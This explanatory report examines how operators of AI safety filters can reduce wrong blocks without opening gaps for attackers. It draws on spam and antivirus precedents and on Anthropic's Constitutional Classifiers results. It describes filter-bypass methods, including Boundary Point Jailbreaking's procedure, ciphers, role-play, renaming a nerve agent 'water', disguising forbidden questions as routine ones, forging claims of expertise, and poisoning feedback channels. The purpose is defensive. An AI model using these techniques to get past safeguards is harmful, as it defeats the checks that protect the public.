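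Pal and colleagues also remove duplicates and limit how many examples can come from one source, so that a single user can't dominate the sample. With this limit, heavy users count for less than their share of traffic, so an operator who wants the rate per request needs to correct for this or draw a separate sample without the limit.

Sampling can therefore confirm within days that a patch has reduced wrong blocks, but it can't show that misses have stayed level. If a patch let in another 40 harmful requests with low scores, the samples in the table would almost certainly look the same. An operator has to learn about such misses mostly from deliberate attacks on the filter and from incident reports.

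### Confirming and reproducing an incident

Incident reports leave out some of the bypasses that people know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find bypasses still have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies. Anthropic had opened a reporting channel for Fable 5 the month before, but a single company's channel doesn't help someone whose technique works on several companies' models. A month with few reports may mean only that researchers kept their findings to themselves.

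Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A new report of a bypass therefore doesn't prove that the filter has got worse. The operator needs to know how serious the bypass is and whether a recent patch made it possible.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a standing US government process for handling jailbreak reports. Officials would receive the report, reproduce the attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, and assess the risk before choosing a response. According to CNAS, in the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said it had seen only "verbal evidence" of the bypass, while officials relied on a partner they considered highly credible. The two sides were arguing about severity without an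 agreed reproduction of the attack.

Before changing a filter in response to a reported attack, an operator needs the full conversation, the versions of the model and the filter, the account's level of access, and the identity of the model that answered. If the filter sent the request to a fallback model, the filter worked, and any harm came from the fallback. Attacks often succeed only some of the time, so the operator should run each one repeatedly and record the success rate. Someone with the relevant expertise should then check that the output works, since a model can produce a convincing exploit that does nothing.

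Variants matter because a reported prompt may be only one of many that the same method can generate. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. The attacker starts with harmful prompts that the system always refuses and distorts their text until some get through. The attacker then adjusts the attack text to raise the share that gets through, while gradually removing the distortion. By the end, the attack works on readable prompts. If only the final text were blocked, the attacker could run the procedure again.

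The operator should also run the attack repeatedly on the version from before the last patch, to see whether that patch let the attack in. This takes little effort if the operator has kept the old version. If the attack succeeds on both versions, reversing the patch won't stop it.

### Grading what a bypass gives an attacker

Anthropic's July post also contains a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which the company developed with partners in its Glasswing security programme. It grades a bypass on four axes.

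| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing beyond them | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success within a try or two |
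| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a level from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, grading stops and the bypass is level 0, however easily it spreads. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks is level 4, while a database attack like those in common tutorials is level 0.

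Capability gain depends on the quality of the output. A bypass that produces a hundred suspected vulnerabilities scores lower if only an expert can tell which are real, because the attacker still needs that expertise. Ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models, so a bypass can be easy to use and still produce output that only a hacker could exploit.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it when the bypass has revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software, when the operator has no quick fix, or when the bypass combines dangerously with another open one. This rule is sensible when a company grades its own product, since the company will be tempted to play down an embarrassing finding. But the company will still be tempted to give low scores on the axes in the first place.

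Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. If a bypass had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a bypass leads a model to do the same thing today, the gain is zero and the bypass is level 0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Each grade therefore needs a date, because grades can change even when the filter doesn't. If the average grade of reported bypasses falls over a year, the filter may have improved, or public tools may have caught up with what the bypasses offered. That public baseline also rises whenever any company releases a stronger model, including the company doing the grading. A bypass's grade can also go up, because a secret technique scores zero for discoverability until somebody publishes it.

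Adding the axes together can give a higher score to a bypass that helps attackers less. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A narrow, difficult and secret bypass that gives experts a major new capability scores 4, while a public, easy and broad one that adds only slightly to existing tools scores 13. Reviewers can raise the first rating but can't lower the second, so an operator that relies only on the calculated level may rush to tighten its filter over a bypass that gives attackers little.

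Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak scale will run into the same problem as CVSS, the 0-to-10 scoring system for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its draft. CVSS gave security teams a common language, but many used its scores alone to decide what to fix first, without asking whether attackers were using a flaw or whether the affected system was exposed. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced federal repair deadlines based on CVSS with a method that takes more account of context. Resilient Cyber says context matters for jailbreaks too, since a bypass on a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same bypass on an agent that controls a company's servers.

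The post's other main objection is that companies shouldn't run the scale used to grade their own models. Its author is a founding member of a competing project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System at the security foundation OWASP, and recommends doing the work there, but the objection holds regardless of that interest. The point about context applies more to businesses that deploy a model than to the filter's operator, who may not know what each customer has connected to the model. But the operator can at least grade chat and agent products separately.

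CNAS's proposed scale would partly do this. Its depth axis distinguishes a bypass that works for one answer from one that lasts through a conversation or a long automated task. Its other axes are universality, the danger of what the bypass unlocks, and how widely the technique could spread. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring guide for a bug-bounty programme, uses a scale from 0 to 10 that also gives higher scores to techniques that work on many vendors' models. That helps a bounty programme decide what to pay for, but it is less useful for judging how well one operator's filter works.

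A possible successor to Anthropic's draft appeared in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a CVSS-style system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which overlap with three of Anthropic's axes. The forum's members are AI developers, so the objection to self-grading applies to its proposal too.

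### When the complaint channel is under attack

A filter that learns from feedback gives attackers another way to attack it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), poisoned the training data of SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on its incoming mail, that the attacker can only send messages, and that the organisation correctly labels all of those messages as spam.

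The attacker filled the messages with ordinary words. SpamBayes scores each word by dividing the share of spam that contains it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. Suppose "meeting" appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is about 0.09, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. After the attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the word, its score rises to about 0.68. If each message contains most of the words people use, the scores of nearly all words rise in the same way.

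Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of 92,189 emails. In one experiment they trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages containing 90,000 common words from internet discussion groups. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Most people would switch off such a filter and then receive all the spam. A check on length might have caught the attack messages, though, because at 2% of the messages they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail together.

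A more focused attack needed less text. An attacker who wants to stop a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, can send spam containing words likely to appear in it. In tests on 20 target emails, guessing 30% of the words in each email was enough to change the filter's verdict on 60% of the emails.

The researchers also tried two defences. One trained the filter with and without each new message and rejected any message that reduced its accuracy on other mail too much. This defence caught every dictionary-style attack message in a small trial and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack because that attack affected a future email that wasn't in the test data. The other defence reset the filter's thresholds after each retraining. This stopped the filter from classifying legitimate mail as spam, but the filter then labelled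 nearly all real spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages.

These percentages don't apply to AI safety filters, which don't score words one at a time. But feedback exposes these filters to a more direct attack. Nelson and colleagues limited their attacker to messages labelled as spam, and noted that getting attack messages labelled as legitimate could do more harm. Someone who appeals a correct block is asking for the legitimate label. The pool of appeals is also small. If the example filter receives 500 genuine complaints a month, 56 false ones would make up a tenth of the total.

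An attacker could also get a filter loosened without filing false complaints, by causing it to block legitimate requests. If an operator automatically trains its filter to block anything that resembles a reported attack, an attacker can submit attacks worded like ordinary virology or programming questions. The filter will then block more legitimate requests, genuine users will complain, and the operator may loosen the filter.

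The first protection is to treat a thumbs-down or an appeal as a reason to review a request, never as the request's label. At Uber, according to Pal and colleagues, these signals start an investigation but can't change the active policy automatically. A separate program proposes changes, but it can't alter labels or approve its own proposals. When the team splits examples into one set for designing a change and another for checking it, it keeps near-duplicates and messages from the same attack campaign in the same set. Otherwise an attacker's messages could end up in both sets and make a bad change look good.

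Operators who retrain on feedback should also test its effect, as Nelson and colleagues did, but with harmful requests from the same subject area as the feedback. If a batch of appeals concerns cell culture, a general accuracy test could miss the damage, just as their defence missed the focused attack. The hardest problem is telling whether different accounts belong to the same person, because Uber's limit on examples from one source works only if an attacker can't easily open many accounts. Giving more weight to verified or long-standing accounts would help, but the operator would then learn less about how the filter affects new and anonymous users.

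## Loosening by threshold, exception or narrower scope

An operator who has confirmed that a filter blocks too many harmless requests can raise the blocking threshold, exempt requests that have some reassuring feature, or narrow what the rules prohibit. Each change can reduce complaints within days without a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The changes differ in how they could help an attacker and in how easily the operator can see the damage.

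### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold releases only the requests whose scores fall between the old and new settings. The operator can therefore use last month's logged scores to list every request the patch would have released.

In the earlier example of a service with 10,000,000 harmless requests a month, raising the threshold cut wrong blocks from 50,000 to 10,000 and raised misses from 20 to 60. The change released 40,040 requests, 40 of them harmful. If reviewers label a random 5,000 of these, they will find about five harmful ones, which gives a 95% range of roughly 13 to 93 for the whole group. This estimate is usable because the sample comes only from the released requests, whereas labeling 5,000 requests from all allowed traffic told the operator almost nothing about misses.

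That estimate covers only what people sent under the old threshold. A higher threshold also helps attackers whose requests still score above it, because they need to lower their scores by less to get through. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this for spam as a game. The filter tries to classify messages correctly, while the spammer looks for the easiest set of changes that gets a message through and gives up if even that isn't worth the effort.

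Their filter used naive Bayes, the standard method at the time. It starts from the overall odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by a factor for each word, which is roughly the share of spam containing the word divided by the share of legitimate mail containing it. The filter blocks the message if the final odds are high enough. In the experiments, a correct decision earned one point, letting spam through lost one point, and blocking a legitimate message lost *c* points, with *c* set to 10, 100 or 1,000, so blocking is worthwhile only when the odds of spam exceed (1 + *c*)/2. The table shows the results on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list.

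| Cost of a wrong block | Probability of spam needed to block | Wrong blocks | Misses | Misses after the spammer adds words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 2 | 94 | 481 |
| 100 | 98% | 1 | 124 | 481 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1 | 165 | 481 |

Raising the cost setting from 10 to 100 rescued one legitimate message and let 30 more spam messages through. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 rescued none and let through another 41. The cost setting could also affect which words the filter measured, so the threshold may not have been the only change. Once few wrong blocks remain, raising a threshold further adds misses and can correct very few errors.

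Raising the threshold also helps attackers. The odds needed for a block rise 91-fold from the lowest setting to the highest. A word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam lowers the odds about tenfold, so a spammer would need roughly two fewer such words at the highest setting. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) reports that, in a brief test, filters that blocked 5% of legitimate mail were more vulnerable to added words than filters that blocked 10%, but it gives no figures for this.

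In the last column of the table, the spammer knew exactly how the filter worked and could add up to 20 words. All 481 messages got through at every setting. Once an attacker has an easy way to lower the score, the exact threshold hardly matters.

Raising the threshold is a good choice when almost all the requests it would newly allow are harmless and the serious attacks known to the operator still score well above the new threshold. The operator can check both conditions before deploying the patch. If the patch goes badly, restoring the old threshold brings back every old decision, although answers already given cannot be taken back. Raising the threshold is a poor choice when the false positives are concentrated in one field. If harmless virology questions score very high, the operator would have to loosen the filter for everybody to help the virologists.

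### Exceptions and forged signs of innocence

To add an exception, the operator finds a feature that is common among wrongly blocked requests and rare among harmful ones, then has the filter allow requests with that feature or lower their scores.

Suppose a tenth of the 50,000 wrong blocks mention a well-known security course, and only two of the 980 correctly blocked requests do. An exception for the course releases 5,000 harmless requests and two harmful ones, or one harmful request in about 2,500, compared with one in 1,000 for the higher threshold. But anyone can type the course's name. If the exception overrides the classifier and everyone with a harmful request learns to mention the course, the filter will miss all 1,000 harmful requests a month. This risk would not show up in last month's traffic, because nobody had a reason then to mention the course just to get past the filter.

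SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, had this problem in 2003. It adds points for signs of spam and by default marks a message as spam when the total reaches 5. Some of its rules subtracted points for signs of legitimate mail, such as a header naming a mail program rarely seen in spam. SpamAssassin kept some of these rules in a file headed "compensation for common false positives".

For version 2.50, the developers used a program to find the scores that worked best on a collection of past mail. It gave −5 points or lower to more than twenty of the rules that subtract points for signs of legitimate mail, while most signs of spam could add at most 4.5. In March 2003 a contributor warned, in SpamAssassin's *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores*, that spammers would find these rules tempting, and that a forged message might score so low that the filter would train itself on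 it as legitimate mail.

By May 2003, spammers were faking headers from the mail programs Mutt, Pine and Mozilla, according to *SpamAssassin 2.54* (2003), a notice on the Linux news site LWN. The notice describes a "curious flood of mail" supposedly written in Mutt and Pine at the same time. Under one of the sets of scores in version 2.50, those two headers together took about 12 points off a message's spam score, enough to let through a message with 17 points' worth of spam signs.

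The developers released SpamAssassin 2.54 on 12 May. They announced that it removed the rules spammers had targeted, but the details below the announcement describe those rules as "much less strongly-scored", which matches the SpamAssassin (2003) change log. The release also added a rule against messages that named several mail programs.

Before the release, one developer compared the old and repaired scores on a mail collection that was six weeks out of date. With the repaired scores, misses rose from 1,482 to 1,605 out of 12,036 spam messages, and wrong blocks rose from four to five out of 17,697 legitimate ones. The developer then tried 158 spam messages that earlier 2.5x versions had missed. The number scoring below zero fell from 13 to none, and the average score rose from 4.47 to 5.54, just above the blocking threshold. Misses apparently fell from 94 to 64, though the developer called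 them false positives.

The older mail probably contained few forgeries, so an operator who tested only on that mail would have kept the exceptions. The 158 messages are fairly close to direct evidence that a false-positive fix had let attacks in, since the negative totals disappeared once the developers cut the scores. The evidence lacks a run of the same messages on the version before 2.50.

In version 2.60, SpamAssassin's developers dropped nearly every rule that lowered a message's spam score for a feature spammers could forge. One that survived relied on copyright law. Skoll (2004), in *Check this X-header out*, explains that the company Habeas licensed a copyrighted haiku to legitimate bulk senders and could sue anyone else who used it. SpamAssassin took 8 points off any message containing the poem. Spammers copied it anyway, and Skoll set the rule's score to zero on his own system.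 On another mailing list, guenther, in *SA rules adjustment*, warned that spam with forged Habeas marks could also corrupt what the filter learned about ordinary mail. According to SpamAssassin's *3.0.0 change summary*, the project then began checking the mark against Habeas's own list of users, which the filter could look up itself.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote

A classifier can learn exceptions that no developer wrote. If a word appears mostly in legitimate mail, a spam filter learns to treat it as a sign that a message is legitimate, and spammers can add the word to help their messages get through.

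Lowd and Meek measured how many such words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A spammer who had no access to the filter, and chose words by comparing public text with public spam, needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against a maximum-entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. A spammer who could use test messages to find the best words needed 29 and 9, but the search took more than 60,000 messages. With a smaller search of 3,000 to 4,300 messages, the spammer needed 59 and 20.

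The maximum-entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same false-positive rate. But a spammer who could send test messages could defeat it more easily, because it gave a few words very large weights. Nine words were enough to get spam past it. An operator who compared the filters only on normal traffic would have chosen the more vulnerable one.

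Retraining on the attack messages restored both filters' accuracy, but the fix may not last. When Dalvi and colleagues let their filter and spammer take turns adapting, the two never reached a stable state. The filter learned that spammers were using certain innocent words and stopped counting those words as evidence of legitimate mail. The spammers switched to other words, the filter began to count the old ones again, and the spammers went back to them. Similarly, an exception that an operator withdrew after abuse could come to look safe only because attackers have stopped using it.

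### The Cylance bypass

The clearest precedent outside email is CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to score program files from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at the Sydney security firm took the product apart and found a second component that could override the network. This component held a few dozen entries, each describing a family of software. It classed any file similar enough to an entry as safe or malicious, regardless of the network's score. One entry was named after a popular online game.

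The researchers considered disguising malware as one of the exempted programs, but gave up because the component compared thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. The exception did lead them to guess that Cylance had later retrained the main network to accept the exempted programs, and that the network had come to rely on superficial features of those programs. When they copied such features from the game into malware, the network's classification flipped. The score for Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, went from −852 to 999, so changing the threshold would not have helped.

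Published success rates for the bypass differ. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US body that coordinates reports of software flaws, says it worked on about 85% of malicious files tested, and on 50% in Cylance's internal tests. Skylight Cyber reached nearly 89% on 384 files with a strengthened version of the disguise. None of these accounts explains why Cylance's figure is lower, which could be due to the choice of malware or how hard each side tried. CERT Coordination Center judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

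BlackBerry Cylance (2019) admitted the flaw but denied that it was universal, saying it could bypass one component "in certain circumstances". The disagreement is partly about what "universal" means. Cunningham and colleagues define it for AI filters as success on a majority of targets, which would include 85% but not 50%.

The claim that Cylance added the second component to fix false positives is an inference. Skylight Cyber labels it speculation, and suggests that the main network had been producing both false positives and false negatives and that the developers were short of time. KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, writes that the purpose was "supposedly" to reduce false positives. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight Cyber's chief executive, was more definite in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), saying of Cylance, "They were getting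 false positives for games". In SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, Cylance attributes the problem to the manipulation of one type of feature and doesn't mention false positives. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, came closest to confirming part of the claim when he told Vice that in teaching the network what good files look like, "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

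To fix the flaw, Cylance added checks to the code that reads files, so that tampered features would no longer affect the score. It also strengthened the network to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that these changes had "fully remediated" the flaw.

The CERT Coordination Center was less sure. It expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this view on neural networks for face recognition and self-driving cars, which researchers had repeatedly fooled, but acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether program files were as easy to manipulate. On 7 September, seven weeks after the disclosure, Skylight Cyber reported that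 its original attack still worked on the home edition, but it had no way to check the business edition.

The repair may also have increased false positives. Ashkenazy argued that the bias towards games was there for a reason, and that Cylance would struggle to remove it without causing more of them. Permeh expected retraining to be quick. The company's statements don't include a false-positive rate from before or after the patch, so they don't show who was right.

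KuppingerCole concluded that developers should remove false positives by training the classifier properly, not by using overrides, but this only partly fits the case. If Skylight Cyber's reconstruction is correct, the weakness was in the trained network, and training it to agree with the exceptions may have caused it. The reconstruction is untested, since nobody has published a test of the attack on a version of the product without the second component. The Cylance case is good evidence that attackers can exploit a filter's trust in known harmless software, but weaker evidence that a particular false-positive patch created that trust.

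### What carries over to language-model filters

Malware still runs, and spam still advertises its product, after someone adds harmless material. A request to a language model is harder to pad because the model has to understand it and give a useful answer. If the classifier also checks the answer, dangerous instructions there are still dangerous whatever the user wrote in the request. Lowd and Meek's word counts therefore can't be used to estimate how hard it is to get past a modern AI filter.

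Skylight Cyber also had Cylance's whole product on its own computers and could read the scores in a log file. Users of a hosted AI model usually learn only whether the filter has blocked them, and an operator can notice an account that sends 60,000 test messages. This protection is limited because attackers using Boundary Point Jailbreaking learn from which prompts get through. A company that publishes its filter for others to download loses most of this protection.

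The problem of forged evidence does carry over. People asking an AI model for help can falsely claim to have a certain job, to be taking a course or to have a client's permission, so a filter that gives weight to such claims has an exception anyone can use. For much the same reason, Anthropic kept its coding agent's commentary away from the classifier that checks the agent's actions. The ten split-up attacks on Fable 5.1 also relied on looking harmless.

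The harm from a mistake is different too. Dalvi and colleagues could treat one missed spam message as relatively insignificant, and SpamAssassin's developers could leave an exception in place until spammers abused it, then withdraw it. The operator of a biology filter can't safely wait for abuse to reveal a bad exception if a single miss might do serious harm.

Before adding an exception, an operator can take requests that the filter correctly blocks, add the exempted feature to each, and count how many now pass. This directly tests whether forging the feature would get attacks through, which ordinary traffic can't show. After release, the operator can track how often the feature appears. A sudden rise suggests copying, and so do combinations that honest users wouldn't produce, such as mail that appears to come from two programs at once. The operator can also limit how much an exception can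 do. One participant in the SpamAssassin discussion proposed capping the total reduction from all good signs at 5 points, so that a spammer who forged many of them would gain little.

Exceptions are safest when they depend on something the user can't write into the prompt, such as an account the operator has verified. An exception for one exact input can also be reasonable. If a filter keeps blocking a standard exam question, the operator can allow that question word for word, and an attacker who copies it will only get its answer. Allowing everything that resembles the question would be much riskier.

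### Narrowing the scope

To narrow the scope, the operator rewrites the policy to permit some requests the filter used to block, then retrains or re-instructs the classifier to match. The filter will block fewer requests even if the classifier is no better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose an operator takes 1,000 requests that the old version blocked and runs them through the new one, which blocks 400. The operator can announce a 60% reduction. Reviewers then compare the 600 released requests with both sets of rules and find that the old rules forbade 400 of them, which the new rules permit. The other 200 were harmless and permitted under both, but the old classifier had mistaken them for forbidden requests.

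| Requests | Blocked by the old version | Blocked by the new version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly permitted by the rules | 400 | 0 | 100% |
| Same status under both sets of rules | 600 | 400 | 33% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 60% |

The policy change accounts for two-thirds of the fall. Blocks fell by a third among the 600 requests whose status stayed the same, which is the evidence that the classifier improved.

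The definition of a false positive can change the reported reduction further. Suppose that 100 of the 400 requests still blocked are wrong blocks, and that a false positive means a block on something the rules permit. If the company judges each version by the rules in force at the time, false positives fell from 300 to 100, or 67%. If it applies the new rules to both versions, they fell from 700 to 100, or 86%. The company could truthfully publish 60%, 67% or 86% for the same patch. Anthropic's 60% figure for Fable 5.1 is ambiguous in this way.

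A sample of old blocks also omits requests that only the new version blocks. If there are 100 of those in the same traffic, total blocks fell to 500 and the true reduction is 50%. The operator has to run both versions on the same sample of all traffic to find them. Reviewers also need to label the 200 requests credited to better discrimination, because any harmful ones are new misses.

An attacker needs no bypass to get the newly permitted answers. The requests look like normal use, the operator has no reason to pay bug bounties for them, and they won't appear in its count of misses if it counts only breaches of the current rules. If eight of the 400 newly permitted requests came from people who meant harm, eight more harmful requests got through while the official miss rate stayed the same. The operator can still detect this by labelling a fixed set of requests according to the harm the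 answers could do, and keeping those labels when the policy changes. Testers should also check what harm someone could do by combining permitted answers, since the rules are usually applied to one request at a time.

Narrowing the scope is the right change when the policy itself is wrong, as when a biology filter blocks questions about blood tests, or when the answers add almost nothing to what public tools and weaker models already provide. A higher threshold would allow only the requests that score below it, and an exception only those whose wording fits it, while the written policy would still forbid them all. With a narrower scope, users know what they may ask and reviewers know what to count as an error. But it is harder to reverse than a threshold change, because people will have come to rely on the permission in their work.

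## Loosening by a better classifier or by verified access

Raising a threshold, adding an exception or narrowing the scope does not make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With more time, an operator can train a better classifier. The operator can also keep the current filter for most people, verify the specialists it keeps blocking, and give them a looser version. Operators choose these slower fixes in the hope of reducing wrong blocks without helping attackers, and there is fairly good evidence that retraining can do this.

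### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers, a method that starts from a constitution listing forbidden and permitted content in plain English. They published a constitution for chemical weapons. Its list of harmful content covers obtaining, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The list of harmless content is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and school laboratories.

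Some entries in the harmless half are less obvious. Making a fake ID is included because it has nothing to do with chemical weapons, so this classifier should ignore it. Other entries, such as "purification of natural gas", use language from the harmful rules in innocent settings. They probably help stop the classifier from treating a word like "purification" as a warning sign on its own.

A version of Claude that Anthropic trained to help with anything, including harmful tasks, then writes requests in every category and answers to them. Another model removes any refusals because they would spoil the training data. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the remaining ones and rewriting them in the style of known bypasses. Anthropic adds harmless requests from contractors and trains language models on the whole collection. One learns to judge requests, and another scores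 the answer after each word fragment.

The last step is to set the thresholds. The researchers first fixed limits on wrong blocks. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the rate of wrong blocks. Within those limits, the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks.

The harmless rules also help catch attacks. Adding examples generated from them improved robustness by over 40% compared with training on the contractors' harmless requests alone. This is probably because the classifier learns to give ordinary requests lower scores, so the operator can lower the threshold without exceeding the limit on wrong blocks.

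This suggests a way to answer complaints. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced wrong blocks by adding harmless categories that the previous version had refused too often, then retraining. Anthropic took a similar approach to Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. But Sharma and colleagues give no attack results for this retraining process, and the 40% figure applies to the harmless rules as a whole. A category that an operator adds after complaints will usually be closer to forbidden content than cooking or batteries are, and training on such examples can do damage. Sharma and colleagues left the output of their automated attack generator out of the chemical-weapons training data because its supposedly harmless examples resembled the forbidden categories too closely.

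### The first version and the public challenge

The prototype that testers attacked for more than 3,000 hours refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.74%, a 25-fold cut. It also stopped more attacks than the prototype on a sample of prompts from the testing programme, but those prompts predated the new version, and the testers hadn't tried to beat it.

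Anthropic's best-known figures come from a third system, which covered only chemical weapons. On the 10,000 synthetic attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic reports was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Some of the apparent hundredfold improvement, from 44% to 0.38 points, came from covering fewer subjects.

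The average also obscures the higher rate of wrong blocks on specialist questions. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from a standard exam set and 26% of those from a graduate-level one. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness. A more capable classifier can therefore reduce wrong blocks without reducing robustness, at least on a fixed set of attacks.

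The public challenge in February 2025 tested a system of this kind with questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days, and participants found the universal bypass on the sixth or seventh. Those who passed at least one question together spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Their most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water".

Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the result shows the limits of the 4.4% figure, which is an average over a fixed set of attacks. A filter can score well on such a set while a single undiscovered method gets past it every time.

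### Constitutional Classifiers++

Swapping a chemical's name for "water" works best when the answer classifier can't see the request that set up the code. Such attacks led Cunningham and colleagues to adopt the exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the request. They noted that the attacks also make the model less capable. Two that they tried cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. The difference between those two scores worried them because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduce capability even less.

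They built three new designs and compared them with their own build of the older design. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Compute, relative to the older design | Refusals of production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Testers' attempts |
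|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison. Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on production traffic the exchange classifier refused about half as much as the older pair. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier, and would have found about four at the older pair's rate. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, compared with one on the exchange classifier, which is roughly the same rate per attempt. So refusals halved, and people developing new attacks against each system did no better against the exchange classifier. The two systems guarded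 different versions of Claude, although the researchers doubt this mattered much.

The final design added a probe, which is a weighted sum of the main model's activations. The model computes them anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the whole system uses about 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, and argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers.

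In this design, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's slightly more. Fewer than 1% of escalated exchanges are refused. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, measured from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is 32%. The last step raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%, and its one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is close to the number expected at the previous design's rate. The step's clear benefit was an eightfold reduction in computation. Scientists may also face more refusals than the average rate, because the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

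Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal bypass. This is encouraging but not conclusive. Participants in the bounty programme also found no attack that got fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found universal bypasses for it using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### What a retrained filter can let back in

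Attackers can word forbidden requests to match a rule that describes harmless ones. When testers attacked Anthropic's prototype, one of their two most successful methods was to rephrase a forbidden question as a routine one, for example by asking about an unnamed protein instead of a toxin. If an operator responds to complaints from biochemists by adding a rule that permits questions about protein purification, the disguised question will fit that rule.

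Retraining is partly protected against this because the training data includes forbidden requests in many disguises, and an exchange classifier also checks the answer. But Cylance's neural network may have failed in a similar way, by learning to treat superficial features of harmless programs as signs of safety. The operator can also use the forgery test for exceptions here, by rewriting correctly blocked requests in the language of each new harmless rule and running them through both the old and new classifiers.

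The designers trained the 2025 request classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication with the model, whatever the code was for, so someone inventing a harmless cipher with Claude could trigger the filter. An operator facing complaints might well reduce this safety margin. The public challenge suggests caution, since ciphers were among the methods that worked.

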